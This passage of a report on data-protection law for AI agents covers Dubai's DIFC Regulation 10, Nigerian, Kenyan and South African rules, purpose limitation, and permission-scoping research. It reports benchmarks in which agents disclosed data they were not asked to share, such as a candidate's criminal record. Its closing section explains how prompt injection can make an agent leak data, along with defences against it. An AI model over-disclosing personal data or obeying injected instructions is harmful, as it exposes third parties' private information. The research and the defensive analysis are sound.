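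Waystone's *September 2024 WCS Middle East Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that the Commissioner published the certification framework in September 2024. The guidance had stated that nobody should use a system for these high-risk purposes until the requirements existed, which amounted to a ban for the first year.

Certificates were not available immediately after the framework was published, because the Commissioner must first approve the bodies that issue them. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, written before enforcement began, told companies to prepare for certification "once accreditation bodies are established". In January 2026, Mayer Brown still expected further guidance on certification that year. A company that cannot find a certifier cannot lawfully begin a high-risk use, however good its safeguards are. It can test its system in the zone's accelerator programme,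 but that does not replace a certificate.

### The amendments proposed in 2026

Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026 proposed amending Regulation 10 and adding a new Regulation 11. The consultation closed on 18 July, according to Gulf News (2026). The law firm Hadef & Partners (2026) describes the proposals as refinements that do not change how responsibility is divided between deployers and operators.

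Regulation 11 may be the most useful proposal, as it would let the Commissioner recognise other accreditation and certification frameworks. A company whose agent already had a recognised foreign certificate might then avoid a separate procedure in the zone. This could ease a shortage of certifiers, provided the foreign scheme also tests how an agent sets its purposes.

Another change would add safety, including protection from physical harm, to the design principles. The officer would need technical and organisational expertise beyond that of a data protection officer, so companies could not assume that one person was qualified for both jobs. Companies that do not need an officer would still have to make someone responsible for compliance. If no suitable code or certificate existed for a system, the notice would have to describe the system's built-in privacy measures, and the Commissioner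 could request an impact assessment or convene a body to review the system.

The amendments were still awaiting enactment on 9 August 2026, according to the technology consultancy Noqta's article *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026). No report of their enactment appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the safer guide to what companies must do.

### Enforcement since January 2026

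Regulation 10 has been in force since September 2023, but Noqta gives 1 January 2026 as the start of full enforcement. This fits Waystone's earlier report that the zone planned to begin full enforcement early that year. The time between the two dates seems to have been a period of leniency.

Breaches can lead to the fines listed in the law, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). The maximum is $50,000 for breaching the general principles, $75,000 for failing to inform people properly and $100,000 for breaking the rules on automated decisions. In July 2025 the fine for omitting a required impact assessment rose from $20,000 to $50,000. These sums are small for a bank, but the Commissioner can combine them and also impose discretionary fines, which Baker McKenzie describes as uncapped. Misleading statements about an agent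 or its certificates can prompt an investigation.

People can complain to the Commissioner about the outcome of a system's processing. Since July 2025 they have also been able to sue in the DIFC Court without waiting for the Commissioner to act, and to claim compensation for financial and other harm.

The Commissioner's past enforcement is a poor guide to how the office will treat agents. According to DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* page, the Commissioner issued 187 fines in 2021 and 2022, 184 of them for failing to submit or renew a registration. The page lists two formal decisions, both from 2022. Its figures end in mid-2023, before Regulation 10 took effect, so they don't show whether the Commissioner has investigated an agent since then.

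### Is a special rule worth having?

The best argument for Regulation 10 is that it already settles questions other regulators are still discussing. A company cannot claim that, because an agent made its own decisions, nobody was the controller. It must also prepare evidence that affected people can request, whereas elsewhere they may struggle even to learn that an agent was involved.

Even without this rule, the zone's general data protection law would provide much of the same protection, because it requires a stated purpose, accurate data and an impact assessment for high-risk processing. The certification system adds protection only if competent certifiers exist, and the rule on purposes is hard to apply to language models.

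The zone is also an unusually easy place to try such a rule. Its Commissioner inspects at least 100 organisations a year and received only four complaints in the first half of 2023. A national regulator would have to supervise far more companies, many without compliance staff. The Commissioner's independence is also open to question, because the Commissioner's page names Jacques Visser, who is chief legal officer of the authority that runs the zone. Other countries could sensibly copy the definition of deployer and the duty to provide evidence now, but should wait to see whether certification works before copying that too.

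### The hiring example under Regulation 10

An employer in the zone with 400 applicants would need several documents:

| Document | When the employer needs it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before the agent starts | The Commissioner |
| Updated registration | Within 30 days, if the agent changes how the employer uses data | Anyone, on a public register |
| Notice about the agent | When applicants first use a website or app that employs it | Applicants |
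| Evidence of what triggers human intervention, with a risk assessment | On request | Affected applicants, with redactions |
| Register of the agent's uses | On request | Any "relevant party" |
| Certificate and appointment of an Autonomous Systems Officer | Before the agent starts, if it counts as high-risk new technology | Affected applicants can request evidence of certification |

The impact assessment is compulsory because the agent evaluates people systematically and its decisions significantly affect them. The employer needs a certificate only if the agent is "new or different" technology that materially increases the risk. The agent probably meets that test, so the employer should get the certificate before starting. Applicants who email their CVs and never use the system may not receive the special notice, but the general law still requires the employer to tell them about automated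 decisions.

As in the UK, the agent may read the CVs and a referee's letter, but not the rest of the mailbox or the old customer database, even if a manager approves the search. The employer must normally tell applicants within a month about data it has collected from the web.

The inference about a chronic illness is less clearly unlawful here than in Brazil or South Korea. Sensitive data includes anything that directly or indirectly concerns someone's health, which should cover a wrong guess too. But the law permits the use of such data when it is necessary for an employer's rights and duties in recruitment, or when people have made the data public themselves. The employer might invoke the second exception if the applicant had posted on a public forum. It would still have to show that the inference was fair, accurate and necessary for the job, which it could rarely do.

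If the agent decides by itself to keep its notes for later vacancies, it has set a new purpose. For a high-risk system, a human must approve that purpose first, and the employer must also tell the applicants and have a legal basis. Applicants can ask to see the notes and have them corrected.

The 380 rejected applicants can object to a solely automated decision unless it was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, as Baker McKenzie explains. The UK's former near-ban had the same exceptions, and they are just as hard to rely on in recruitment here. Applicants can also challenge the outcome before the Commissioner or sue.

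The 2023 list of places with adequate data protection includes California but not the rest of Dubai. The employer could therefore send the applications to a model hosted in California without extra safeguards, but would normally need the Commissioner's standard contractual clauses to send them to one hosted elsewhere in Dubai.

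## Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa: strong rights, and how they have been enforced

Unlike Dubai's financial centre, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa have no special rule for autonomous systems, but their general data protection laws all restrict solely automated decisions. Kenya's law goes furthest, because a person rejected by an AI agent can demand a new decision that is not solely automated, and the organisation must comply. Enforcement against foreign companies has had mixed results. Nigeria's regulator ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million and later set its own order aside, while a Kenyan court ordered the company behind Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected.

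The Nigerian and Kenyan laws cover foreign organisations that process data about people in those countries, so an employer in Lisbon whose agent screens applicants in Lagos or Nairobi must comply. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) covers a foreign organisation only if it uses means of processing inside South Africa. The same employer may therefore be outside POPIA if it screens applicants in South Africa with an agent run from Portugal.

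### Three versions of the automated decision right

Section 37 of the *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a written law with safeguards authorises it, or if the person has consented. The organisation must also let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This duty is in a separate subsection, so it should apply even when an exception does.

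Section 35 of Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) provides a right with much the same exceptions, but adds a procedure to follow after a decision is made. The organisation must notify the person in writing that it has made a solely automated decision. The person can then ask it to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. The organisation must consider any relevant information the person provides, comply with the request and report the outcome in writing. The new decision can still go against the person. The Act requires each step within a "reasonable" time but sets no number of days.

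Kenya Law's *The Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) also require the organisation to explain the logic involved, prevent errors and eliminate discriminatory effects. However, they define an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement". An employer could argue that 380 rejections fall outside this definition because a manager approved them with one click. That argument is weaker under the Act, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and regulations should not take away a right that an Act grants.

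Section 71 of POPIA (LawLibrary, *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*, 2013) covers only automated processing intended to profile someone, such as by assessing their performance at work, creditworthiness, health or conduct. An agent that ranks job applicants does this, but one that rejects every application sent after the deadline probably does not. Unusually, the section also protects companies, so a small firm could invoke it if a bank's agent refused it a loan.

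| | Nigeria | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception for contracts | The decision must be necessary for the contract | The decision must be necessary for the contract | A connection with the contract is enough, if the organisation has met the person's request or provides safeguards |
| Exception for consent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice of automated decisions | Before collecting the data | When using automated decisions, and in writing after each significant one | No specific duty to give notice |
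| What the person can demand | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | Reconsideration, or a new decision that is not solely automated | A chance to respond, with enough information about the logic to do so |

South Africa's safeguards do not require a human to read the response, so an organisation could have another program do it, as with Brazil's right to a review.

### Linking databases in South Africa and Kenya

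POPIA also requires organisations to get the Information Regulator's permission before they begin certain uses of data. The regulator's *Prior Authorisation* page explains that these uses may pose a higher risk to people's rights. Under section 57, an organisation needs permission if it plans both to use unique identifiers for a purpose other than the one it specifically collected them for and to link the information with data from other organisations.

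POPIA defines a unique identifier as one that is assigned to a person, that an organisation uses in its operations, and that uniquely identifies the person to that organisation (LawLibrary, 2021). The Information Regulator's *Revised Guidance Note on applications for Prior Authorisation* (2020) gives identity, bank account and policy numbers as examples.

Suppose a car insurer holds its customers' identity numbers to verify who they are. It asks an agent to find customers who drive more than they declared, and the agent uses the numbers to match customers with a petrol retailer's loyalty records. The insurer needs prior authorisation because it is using the numbers for a new purpose and linking its data with another company's. It would not need authorisation if the agent combined only the insurer's own claims and sales databases, but the new use would still have to be compatible with the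 original purpose.

The rule has a gap because, if the agent matched customers by name and date of birth instead, the insurer could argue that it was not using unique identifiers. Yet this method is just as intrusive and more likely to mistake one customer for another.

The regulator has four weeks to decide whether to investigate in detail, and then up to 13 weeks to do so. If the regulator misses these deadlines, the insurer may presume it has permission. Failing to notify the regulator, or starting too early, is an offence.

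One authorisation is enough unless the processing later departs from what the regulator authorised. This rule suits a fixed program better than an agent, which might add a second retailer's records on its next run. The insurer should name the databases in its application and block the agent from linking any others.

Kenya's equivalent control is the impact assessment, which covers far more agents because it does not depend on identifiers. The regulations require an assessment for significant automated decisions, for innovative uses of technology, and for combining datasets that come from different sources and serve different purposes. Under the Act, organisations must submit the assessment 60 days before processing starts, and may go ahead if the Data Commissioner does not respond within that time. In both countries, how well the control works depends on the regulator's capacity to review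 the submissions it receives.

### Nigeria's directive on emerging technology

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) has issued a General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) with specific duties for organisations that use AI. It took effect on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Commission's General Application and Implementation Directive including cybersecurity regulation*.

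Omaplex's *Critical Assessment Of The Nigerian Data Protection Act–General Application And Implementation Directive* says that an organisation using AI or another emerging technology to process personal data must set technical and organisational parameters for doing so. The parameters must take account of the right against automated decisions and include safeguards for sensitive data. The organisation files them with its compliance audit report. Mondaq's *Use of emerging technologies in data processing* includes tools that make decisions with little human involvement, such as fraud detection, among emerging technologies, so these requirements should also apply to agents.

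Useful parameters for a bank's fraud agent would state which accounts it may inspect, how long it may block a payment and when an employee must take over. But a bank could instead file a page of general promises. The NDPC might not see the parameters until the next audit report, when the agent has been running for months.

The GAID also requires impact assessments for significant automated decisions, innovative software and data transfers abroad, according to IAPP's *From principles to practice*. An agent that uses a language model hosted abroad could meet all three conditions.

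A person who believes an organisation has violated their privacy can send it a Standard Notice to Address Grievance. Mondaq's *Highlights of the Nigeria Data Protection Act General Application and Implementation Directive* explains that the organisation must then report its decision to the NDPC, and that the person can still complain or sue. The NDPC could then learn of an agent's mistakes that otherwise only the company would know about, provided the people affected know an agent was involved.

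### How Nigeria's case against Meta ended

The NDPC began investigating Meta on 20 September 2023 and issued its final orders on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta had not sought express and specific consent for behavioural advertising, which selects adverts based on what people do online. The case concerned more than 60 million people in Nigeria. Besides the $32.8 million, the NDPC ordered Meta to obtain consent, write an impact assessment, stop sending data abroad without approval and stop collecting data about people who did not use its services.

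Meta argued in court that the NDPC had denied it a fair hearing, and threatened to close its operations in Nigeria. The two sides announced in October 2025 that they would settle, and the Federal High Court adopted their agreement on 3 November. *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), a Premium Times investigation based on certified copies and republished by allAfrica, found that the NDPC had set aside all its orders. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards and agreed to pay the NDPC's legal fees.

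The NDPC disputes that it waived the whole sum. It said Meta had paid part of the money to the government and would cover the rest through joint projects, but did not disclose the amount, according to BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue*. The Premium Times account is better documented. A two-year programme of training, research and public awareness began in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

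The NDPC defends the settlement as a way to correct violations without driving businesses away. But a data protection lawyer told Premium Times that Meta had mostly promised to do what the Act already required. The NDPC also agreed not to issue new orders about the same matters, though it can still act against new violations.

For agents, the most important loss is the order about people who did not use Meta's services. The NDPC had declared that users' consent was not a legal basis for collecting other people's data. The order would have been a useful precedent because an agent that reads its user's mailbox constantly collects such data.

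Since then, some private lawsuits have succeeded and others have failed. On 25 September 2026, the High Court of Lagos State ruled for six applicants who had sued Meta over behavioural advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). The judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling necessary for a contract, and held that Meta, not its users, was sending the data abroad. The second holding would make it harder for an agent's supplier to blame users for what they type. The judge awarded the applicants $100,000 of the $200 million they had asked for. Meta had eight weeks to show that it complied with the Act, and it could appeal.

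The judge also found that Meta had breached the duty of care that Nigeria's Act imposes on anyone who processes personal data. In Singapore, by contrast, a rejected job applicant who sues for negligence would first have to show that such a duty existed. But another Nigerian court dismissed a $25 million claim against Meta because the applicant had not proved that it misused her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). People who sue over an agent would have the same difficulty proving misuse, since the company usually holds the logs.

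Nigeria can therefore take a large foreign company to court, but making it pay is harder. The consumer watchdog fined Meta $220 million in a separate case and won the first appeal, but it was negotiating a settlement in September 2026, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

### The Worldcoin judgment in Kenya

Worldcoin, a project of the American company Tools for Humanity, scanned people's irises to prove that they were human and gave them cryptocurrency in return. Kenya's government suspended the scans in August 2023. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, challenged the project in court, and on 5 May 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that the company had collected biometric data without an adequate impact assessment or valid consent. The court held that the consent was invalid because the company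 had used the cryptocurrency to induce people to agree. It ordered the company to delete the data within seven days under the Data Commissioner's supervision.

Both findings in this case would matter for an AI agent, although neither this case nor the Meta case involved one. A deployer in Kenya must complete the assessment before starting, and consent is doubtful if people give it to get something they need, such as a job.

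The judgment gives less reason to expect enforcement against agents that run abroad. Worldcoin had to scan people in person, so the authorities could stop it by closing its sites in Kenya. An agent on a foreign server has no such sites, so the authorities would probably have to act against the Kenyan company that uses it. They also can't easily verify that a foreign company has deleted every copy of its data.

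### The hiring example under the three laws

In Nigeria and Kenya, the employer with 400 applicants must write an impact assessment before its agent starts. Kenya also requires 60 days' notice, which is a long time to keep a vacancy open, so the employer should submit the assessment there before it advertises the post. South Africa's POPIA has no matching section.

The agent can read the CVs under all three laws, because the applicants asked the employer to consider them. But Kenya's list of sensitive data includes marital status, property details and the names of a person's spouse and children, so the employer should ask applicants to leave these out. As in Brazil, the agent may read a referee's letter but should not have access to the rest of the mailbox. Nigeria's Act expressly rules out relying on legitimate interest when people would not reasonably expect their data to be used in that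 way.

The employer would normally need the customers' consent to use the old customer database for hiring. Section 57 of POPIA does not apply to searching that database, because it belongs to the employer. It could apply if the agent used applicants' identity numbers to find them in another company's records.

If the agent searches the web, a Kenyan employer must tell applicants within 14 days that it has collected data about them indirectly. Nigeria requires the employer to tell them beforehand, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. South Africa lets the employer reuse information that applicants have deliberately made public, but not everything that others have posted about them.

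Inferring that the applicant has a chronic illness breaches Nigerian law unless she consented or another narrow exception applies, and there is no exception for posting in a patients' forum. Kenyan law is stricter. It allows only health care providers and people with a duty of professional secrecy to process health data, so an ordinary employer probably could not record the inference at all. In South Africa, the employer might argue that the applicant had made her illness public. That argument applies better to her post than to the agent's inference, and it fails if the forum was open only to patients.

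All three laws limit how long the employer may keep the agent's notes, and reusing them for later vacancies would need a separate justification. POPIA also sets a minimum retention period. An organisation that has used a record to make a decision about someone must keep it long enough for that person to request access. As in India, the employer should therefore archive the notes where the agent cannot access them. In Kenya, applicants can get access within seven days, which is faster than in Brazil or South Korea.

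The 380 rejections are probably unlawful in Nigeria and Kenya because the employer would struggle to show that automation was necessary, as under the UK's old rule. Consent is a weak alternative because Kenya's regulations do not accept it as free if it is a non-negotiable condition or if refusing would harm the person, as with a compulsory box in an application form. The Kenyan employer must also notify all 380 applicants in writing, and any of them can demand a new decision. In South Africa, the rejections are connected with a possible employment contract, so they are lawful if the employer explains the logic and lets the applicants respond.

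The employer can send the applications to a model abroad only if the destination provides adequate protection or the law accepts another ground for the transfer. In South Africa, the employer would also need prior authorisation to send a note about the applicant's illness to a destination without adequate protection. Under Kenya's Act, a model company that goes beyond the employer's instructions, for instance by training its own products on the applications, becomes a controller for that use.

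## Whether an agent can be kept to its stated purpose

Every law in the preceding sections limits what an organisation may do with personal data it already holds. An AI agent strains these limits when it reuses data for a new purpose, combines data from several sources, or infers sensitive facts that nobody gave it.

| Law | Reusing data for a new purpose | Combining sources | Inferring sensitive facts |
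|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Must fit the original purpose or have its own legal basis | General rules | Strict rules apply if the inference could harm the person |
| India | Needs fresh consent or a use on the legal list | General rules | No sensitive category, but the legal basis is doubtful |
| South Korea | Allowed if reasonably related, otherwise needs separate consent | General rules, which expressly cover connecting data | Needs separate consent or a law that permits it |
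| China | Needs new consent if the first use relied on consent | General rules, with separate consent to share data between controllers | Needs separate consent and a real need |
| Japan | Allowed if reasonably related, otherwise needs consent | General rules | Unclear whether the consent rule applies |
| Singapore | Needs consent if materially different and not what a reasonable person would consider appropriate | General rules | No special rule |
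| Hong Kong | Needs consent unless directly related | General rules | No special rule |
| United Kingdom | Must be compatible | General rules | Needs a special condition, with extra limits on automated decisions |
| Dubai's financial centre | Must be compatible and within limits that humans set | General rules | Strict rules, with exceptions for recruitment and public data |
| Nigeria | Needs its own justification, usually consent | General rules | Needs consent or a narrow exception |
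| Kenya | Needs its own justification, usually consent | Impact assessment if the datasets serve different purposes | Only care providers and people bound by secrecy may process health data |
| South Africa | Must be compatible | Prior authorisation for some uses of unique identifiers | Restricted, with an exception for facts the person made public |

All twelve laws restrict the reuse of personal data, but only Kenya and South Africa have a special procedure for combining sources. Elsewhere, an organisation mostly has to check whether it may use each source for its purpose. This check can miss the main risk, because two records that are harmless separately may together reveal something sensitive.

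### The trouble with broad and narrow purposes

Suppose a boiler repair company gives an office agent access to email, the calendar, customer records, payment records, the staff rota and the web. If the company states the agent's purpose as "assist the user", almost anything an employee requests falls within it. The agent could even list customers who seem short of money, because this would help the employee who asked.

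If the company states the purpose as "tell customers when their repair will take place", the agent has to stop whenever something unexpected happens. For example, if the calendar shows the engineer is ill, the agent is not allowed to open the rota to find a replacement, because that is not part of telling a customer the date. An employee has to take over, and the company loses much of the benefit of the agent.

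Data minimisation is also harder to apply because, as Inside Privacy explains, it is harder to establish what data is necessary when the scope of an agent's activities is uncertain. The South Korean survey found that some organisations are also unsure for what purposes they may use the data an agent combines.

It would be impractical for the repair company to write a separate notice in advance for every combination of sources, even with only six sources. Six sources give 2⁶ = 64 possibilities, or 57 after excluding the empty combination and the six single sources. Seven sources would give 120 combinations, and ten would give 1,013.

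Most of the 57 combinations are harmless, so the company would do better to block only the risky ones. It could, for example, prevent the agent from using email and payment records in the same task. But then the agent could not help a customer who disputes a bill by email. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested such bans at a fictional company. They removed 11.5% to 13.6% of three departments' access, but also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks.

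### Fixing the purpose, asking for consent or limiting tools

One reply is to set the purpose separately for each task. When an employee asks the agent to move a customer's repair to Friday, the agent may use the calendar, the rota and the customer's telephone number, but not her payment history. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces such limits. The deployer writes a policy that assigns each tool to a declared purpose and lists the data necessary for that purpose. In the paper's example, a shop's agent may look up a customer's email address and order number to give a refund. The monitor can detect an attempt to use the data for analytics, which is not a declared purpose, or to collect the customer's date of birth.

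Even if a company fixes the purpose for each task, the task must still fit the reason the company collected the data, so an employee cannot make a new purpose lawful just by stating it. In Hong Kong, for instance, an employee's request can introduce a new purpose even when the agent needs no further access. An employer would also have to divide a task as broad as "find the best candidates" into narrower ones, such as checking whether each applicant has the required licence.

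An agent could also ask for consent when the need arises. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent built to do this. The agent could freely use details such as the user's name or food preferences, but had to request permission before using a telephone or identity number. As under India's consent rules, this works for the agent's own user but not for strangers whose data it comes across. The dual permission debated in China would not supply their consent either.

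The third reply is to restrict what the agent can do, without trying to control its aims. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) point out in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* that a technical mechanism can detect operations but not the reasons for them. The same $50 payment to a merchant could settle an invoice or be a bribe.

One payment token design lets an assistant pay one merchant, up to a fixed amount, within a set period. The assistant can pass on a token with tighter limits but cannot loosen them. The merchant checks each payment, and anyone who spends the token twice reveals the account that withdrew it. The design makes some misuse practically impossible, lets the merchant refuse some, and makes the rest traceable. But it cannot show why a payment was made, so the company still needs rules and people to apply them.

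The same limit applies to personal data. Access controls cannot distinguish between two uses of the same records, which is also why Dubai's Regulation 10 is hard to meet.

Restricting the agent's tools is still the most dependable of the three approaches, because it does not rely on the agent's judgement. It works best when the task determines which tools the agent gets. Deployers can then ask for consent only when an unforeseen need concerns the user's own data.

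### How the technical limits work

If the repair company combined these methods, an employee's request to move a repair to Friday would go through five steps:

1. A permission system outside the model reads the request and decides which tools and data the task needs.
2. The system issues a credential, similar to a temporary key, which opens only the calendar, the rota and this customer's contact details.
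3. The agent loads its notes on repairs, but not those on marketing or debt collection.
4. A filter checks each message and each request to an outside tool before it leaves the company.
5. The credential expires when the task ends, and the company deletes any notes it no longer needs.

Noyan's permission system, which also included the bans on combinations, starts with the most access an employee's department could need. A small language model then predicts which of 15 permissions the task requires. In a test with 100 tasks, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the agent's access, weighted by risk. Adding the task-based predictions raised this to 84.4%.

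However, the system withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a company could realistically use the system to block access only if this figure was below 10%. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. With the small model, the unnecessary permission the system granted most often was to read databases. This is a serious weakness for privacy because a customer database may hold far more personal data than any other source.

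Companies often connect services through OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another on a user's behalf. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that OAuth permissions inevitably give agents too much access because they are not specific to the task. It proposes checking whether each action and its details follow from the user's request. In simulated tests, this check accepted every legitimate task and rejected every malicious action.

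*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems in which an intermediary keeps the credential and carries out approved requests, so the agent never holds a key it could reuse. The AEPD suggests one-time tokens for access to outside services, partly to prevent those services from building profiles of users. But a credential's expiry blocks only future requests. If the agent has already copied a customer's payment history into its notes, the copy remains. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a short-lived certificate for each request, but acknowledges that the certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

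The AEPD recommends considering separate memories for different uses of data, different cases and different users. The memories can be physically separate, or software can keep them apart within one database. A company can also switch off long-term memory for risky subtasks. Telling the agent to ignore earlier information does not have the same effect, because the information remains in storage.

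This would reduce what *PersistBench* (2026) calls cross-domain leakage, in which irrelevant memories from one area of a person's life influence an answer about another. For example, a medical note should not affect an agent's reply about a customer's invoice. But strict separation can also withhold useful facts, such as a customer's need for an engineer who uses sign language. The company would have to decide which facts the agent may use across tasks.

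*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) stresses that permission to read data does not include permission to pass it to an outside tool. A customer's postal address may be appropriate in a delivery request but not in a question to technical support. An outgoing filter can check whether each transfer suits the recipient and the task.

The AEPD recommends minimising the data at each step, not just for the task as a whole. For example, a tool that checks an email's spelling does not need the recipient's name, and the tool that sends the email needs the name but does not have to analyse the text. A fixed list of forbidden words would not be enough, because the same fact can be necessary in one message and excessive in another. *Say Something Else* (2026) concludes that an agent must consider how much information is enough for each message.

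### Agents fill in fields they could leave blank

MyPhoneBench, a test that Tang and colleagues published in April 2026, measured whether agents minimise data during ordinary phone tasks. It contained ten imitation Android apps for services such as medical appointments, food delivery and insurance. Five models attempted 300 tasks. The apps recorded everything an agent typed into a form, even if the agent later deleted it or never submitted the form.

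The researchers tested whether an agent requested permission for unnecessary data, gave a phone number or email address to an irrelevant promotion, or filled in optional personal details. The simulated user approved every request, so the test measured the agent's own restraint. The privacy score in the table averages the results for the situations each agent reached. The last column shows how often an agent completed a task and scored at least 70% for privacy.

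| Model | Tasks completed | Average privacy score | Completed with adequate privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 68.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 77.3% | 45.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 71.0% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 60.5% | 22.0% |

The most persistent failure was filling in optional details. An agent might enter the user's date of birth because the field appeared between two required ones. Tang and colleagues think this happens because agents tend to complete whatever is in front of them, not because they are confused about permissions. The problem was worst in an imitation government app with many identity fields.

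Access controls would not prevent this failure when the agent already has permission to use the data. A filter that passes only the fields the task requires could prevent it, and so could an app that does not display the others.

The last column is more informative than the privacy score alone, because an agent that fails early may never reach the risky forms. Newer versions have replaced at least four of the five models, so the figures describe agents from early 2026, not the best current ones. The pattern still matters because a company that compared only task completion rates would have missed it.

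### Newer agents also disclose too much

Two later tests examined what agents pass on to other people. Both selected difficult tasks on which other agents had already disclosed too much, so their figures do not show how often agents leak data in everyday use.

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages and other apps. On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 96.6% but leaked something in 98.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 included all the required information in 81.2% and leaked something in only 13.7%, so an agent can be useful without leaking in nearly every scenario. But in one case, a user asked Claude to send a colleague the remaining tasks on a to-do list, and it sent all 12, including personal errands involving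 a vet and a dry-cleaner.

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports a larger test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It covered 12 combinations of models and agent software on 936 tasks in 11 apps. The share of tasks with a leak in a single attempt ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software. All 12 combinations completed more than 93% of the tasks, so ability alone did not protect privacy. Some of these models also now have successors.

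Agents were better at protecting obviously sensitive data. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and personal preferences in 84.7%. This is a concern for purpose limitation, which also protects ordinary data. Leak rates could also vary with the software running the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and in 32.5% in Claude Code. A deployer therefore has to test the whole agent, not just the model. Each test should also be repeated, because the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by roughly 4 to 19 percentage points over five attempts.

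In one task, which resembles the hiring example, a recruitment coordinator asked an agent to send an engineering manager an update on the candidates. The agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, found a background check that mentioned an applicant's minor criminal record from 2017 and included it in the email. The coordinator had asked for the documents' original wording but not for the background check. The manager was entitled to know the applicant's qualifications and progress, but not the criminal record. The employer could have prevented the disclosure by giving the agent a version of the file without the background check.

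These tests rely on judgements about what is appropriate, not on court decisions. A human who reviewed a sample from Guo and colleagues' test agreed with 94.3% of the labels for protected information. The disagreements included whether a hotel should receive a guest's preferences, since knowing them might improve the service.

### Can memory reveal something nobody told the agent?

An agent's notes from separate conversations can together reveal a secret that no single note contains. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one conversation and a booking code in another. In a third, the agent reads a directory that links the code to a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the notes reveal that the user is attending counselling there on that date. The agent might mention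 the counselling while helping with something ordinary, such as a packing list.

The researchers created 288 such cases and tested six memory systems, mainly with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They counted a case as a disclosure if the agent revealed the complete secret in at least two of three attempts. This happened in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system, and in 22.9% when the model received every earlier conversation in full. The rates may differ for leading agents because the study used only small and medium-sized open models.

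Replacing the names and codes that linked the notes greatly reduced disclosures, even when the service, place and date were still visible. For one system, the rate fell from 15.0% to 1.9%. A company that checks notes one at a time for sensitive words would therefore miss much of the risk. Keeping a separate memory for each purpose would help if the notes came from different tasks, but not if one task legitimately needed all of them.

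### Filters need to know the task

Goel and Gurevych also tested safeguards, as did Yang and colleagues. In Goel and Gurevych's study, three agents without any safeguard leaked information in 37.7% of scenarios on average. Added instructions, such as telling the agent to identify the recipient and what that person should receive, reduced this to between 12.5% and 15.4%. The agents also included more of the required information.

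A filter on outgoing messages reduced leaks further, to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. Goel and Gurevych explain that the filter removed too much because it had no information about the task.

Yang and colleagues gave their filter information about what the task permitted. With one memory system, disclosures fell from 13.9% of cases to none, and the task completion rate rose from 20.1% to 27.8%. The rise in completion came mainly from tasks that required the agent to leave out personal details, so the filter did not make the agent better in general. Limiting the agent to a single note also eliminated disclosures, but lowered the completion rate to 13.2%.

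The two filters are not directly comparable, but the results suggest that a filter needs a clear statement of the task, which is another reason to define the purpose for each task. Instructions to the agent are also worthwhile, but a company should not rely on them alone, because someone else may be able to give the agent different instructions.

### When an outsider gives the agent instructions

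Prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions to mislead an agent. It works because the model receives an email, document or web page as text, just as it receives the user's request, and may not recognise that it should treat the two differently. If the agent can also open private files and send messages, the hidden instructions could make it disclose someone's data even though the user has done nothing wrong. The disclosure may go unnoticed because the agent may still complete the original task.

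The AEPD recommends a minimum safeguard called the "Rule of 2". An agent should not be able to do all three of these things without human supervision: process content from untrusted sources, access sensitive information, and act automatically. For example, an agent that answers any incoming email should not also have unrestricted access to private files and permission to send its replies unchecked.

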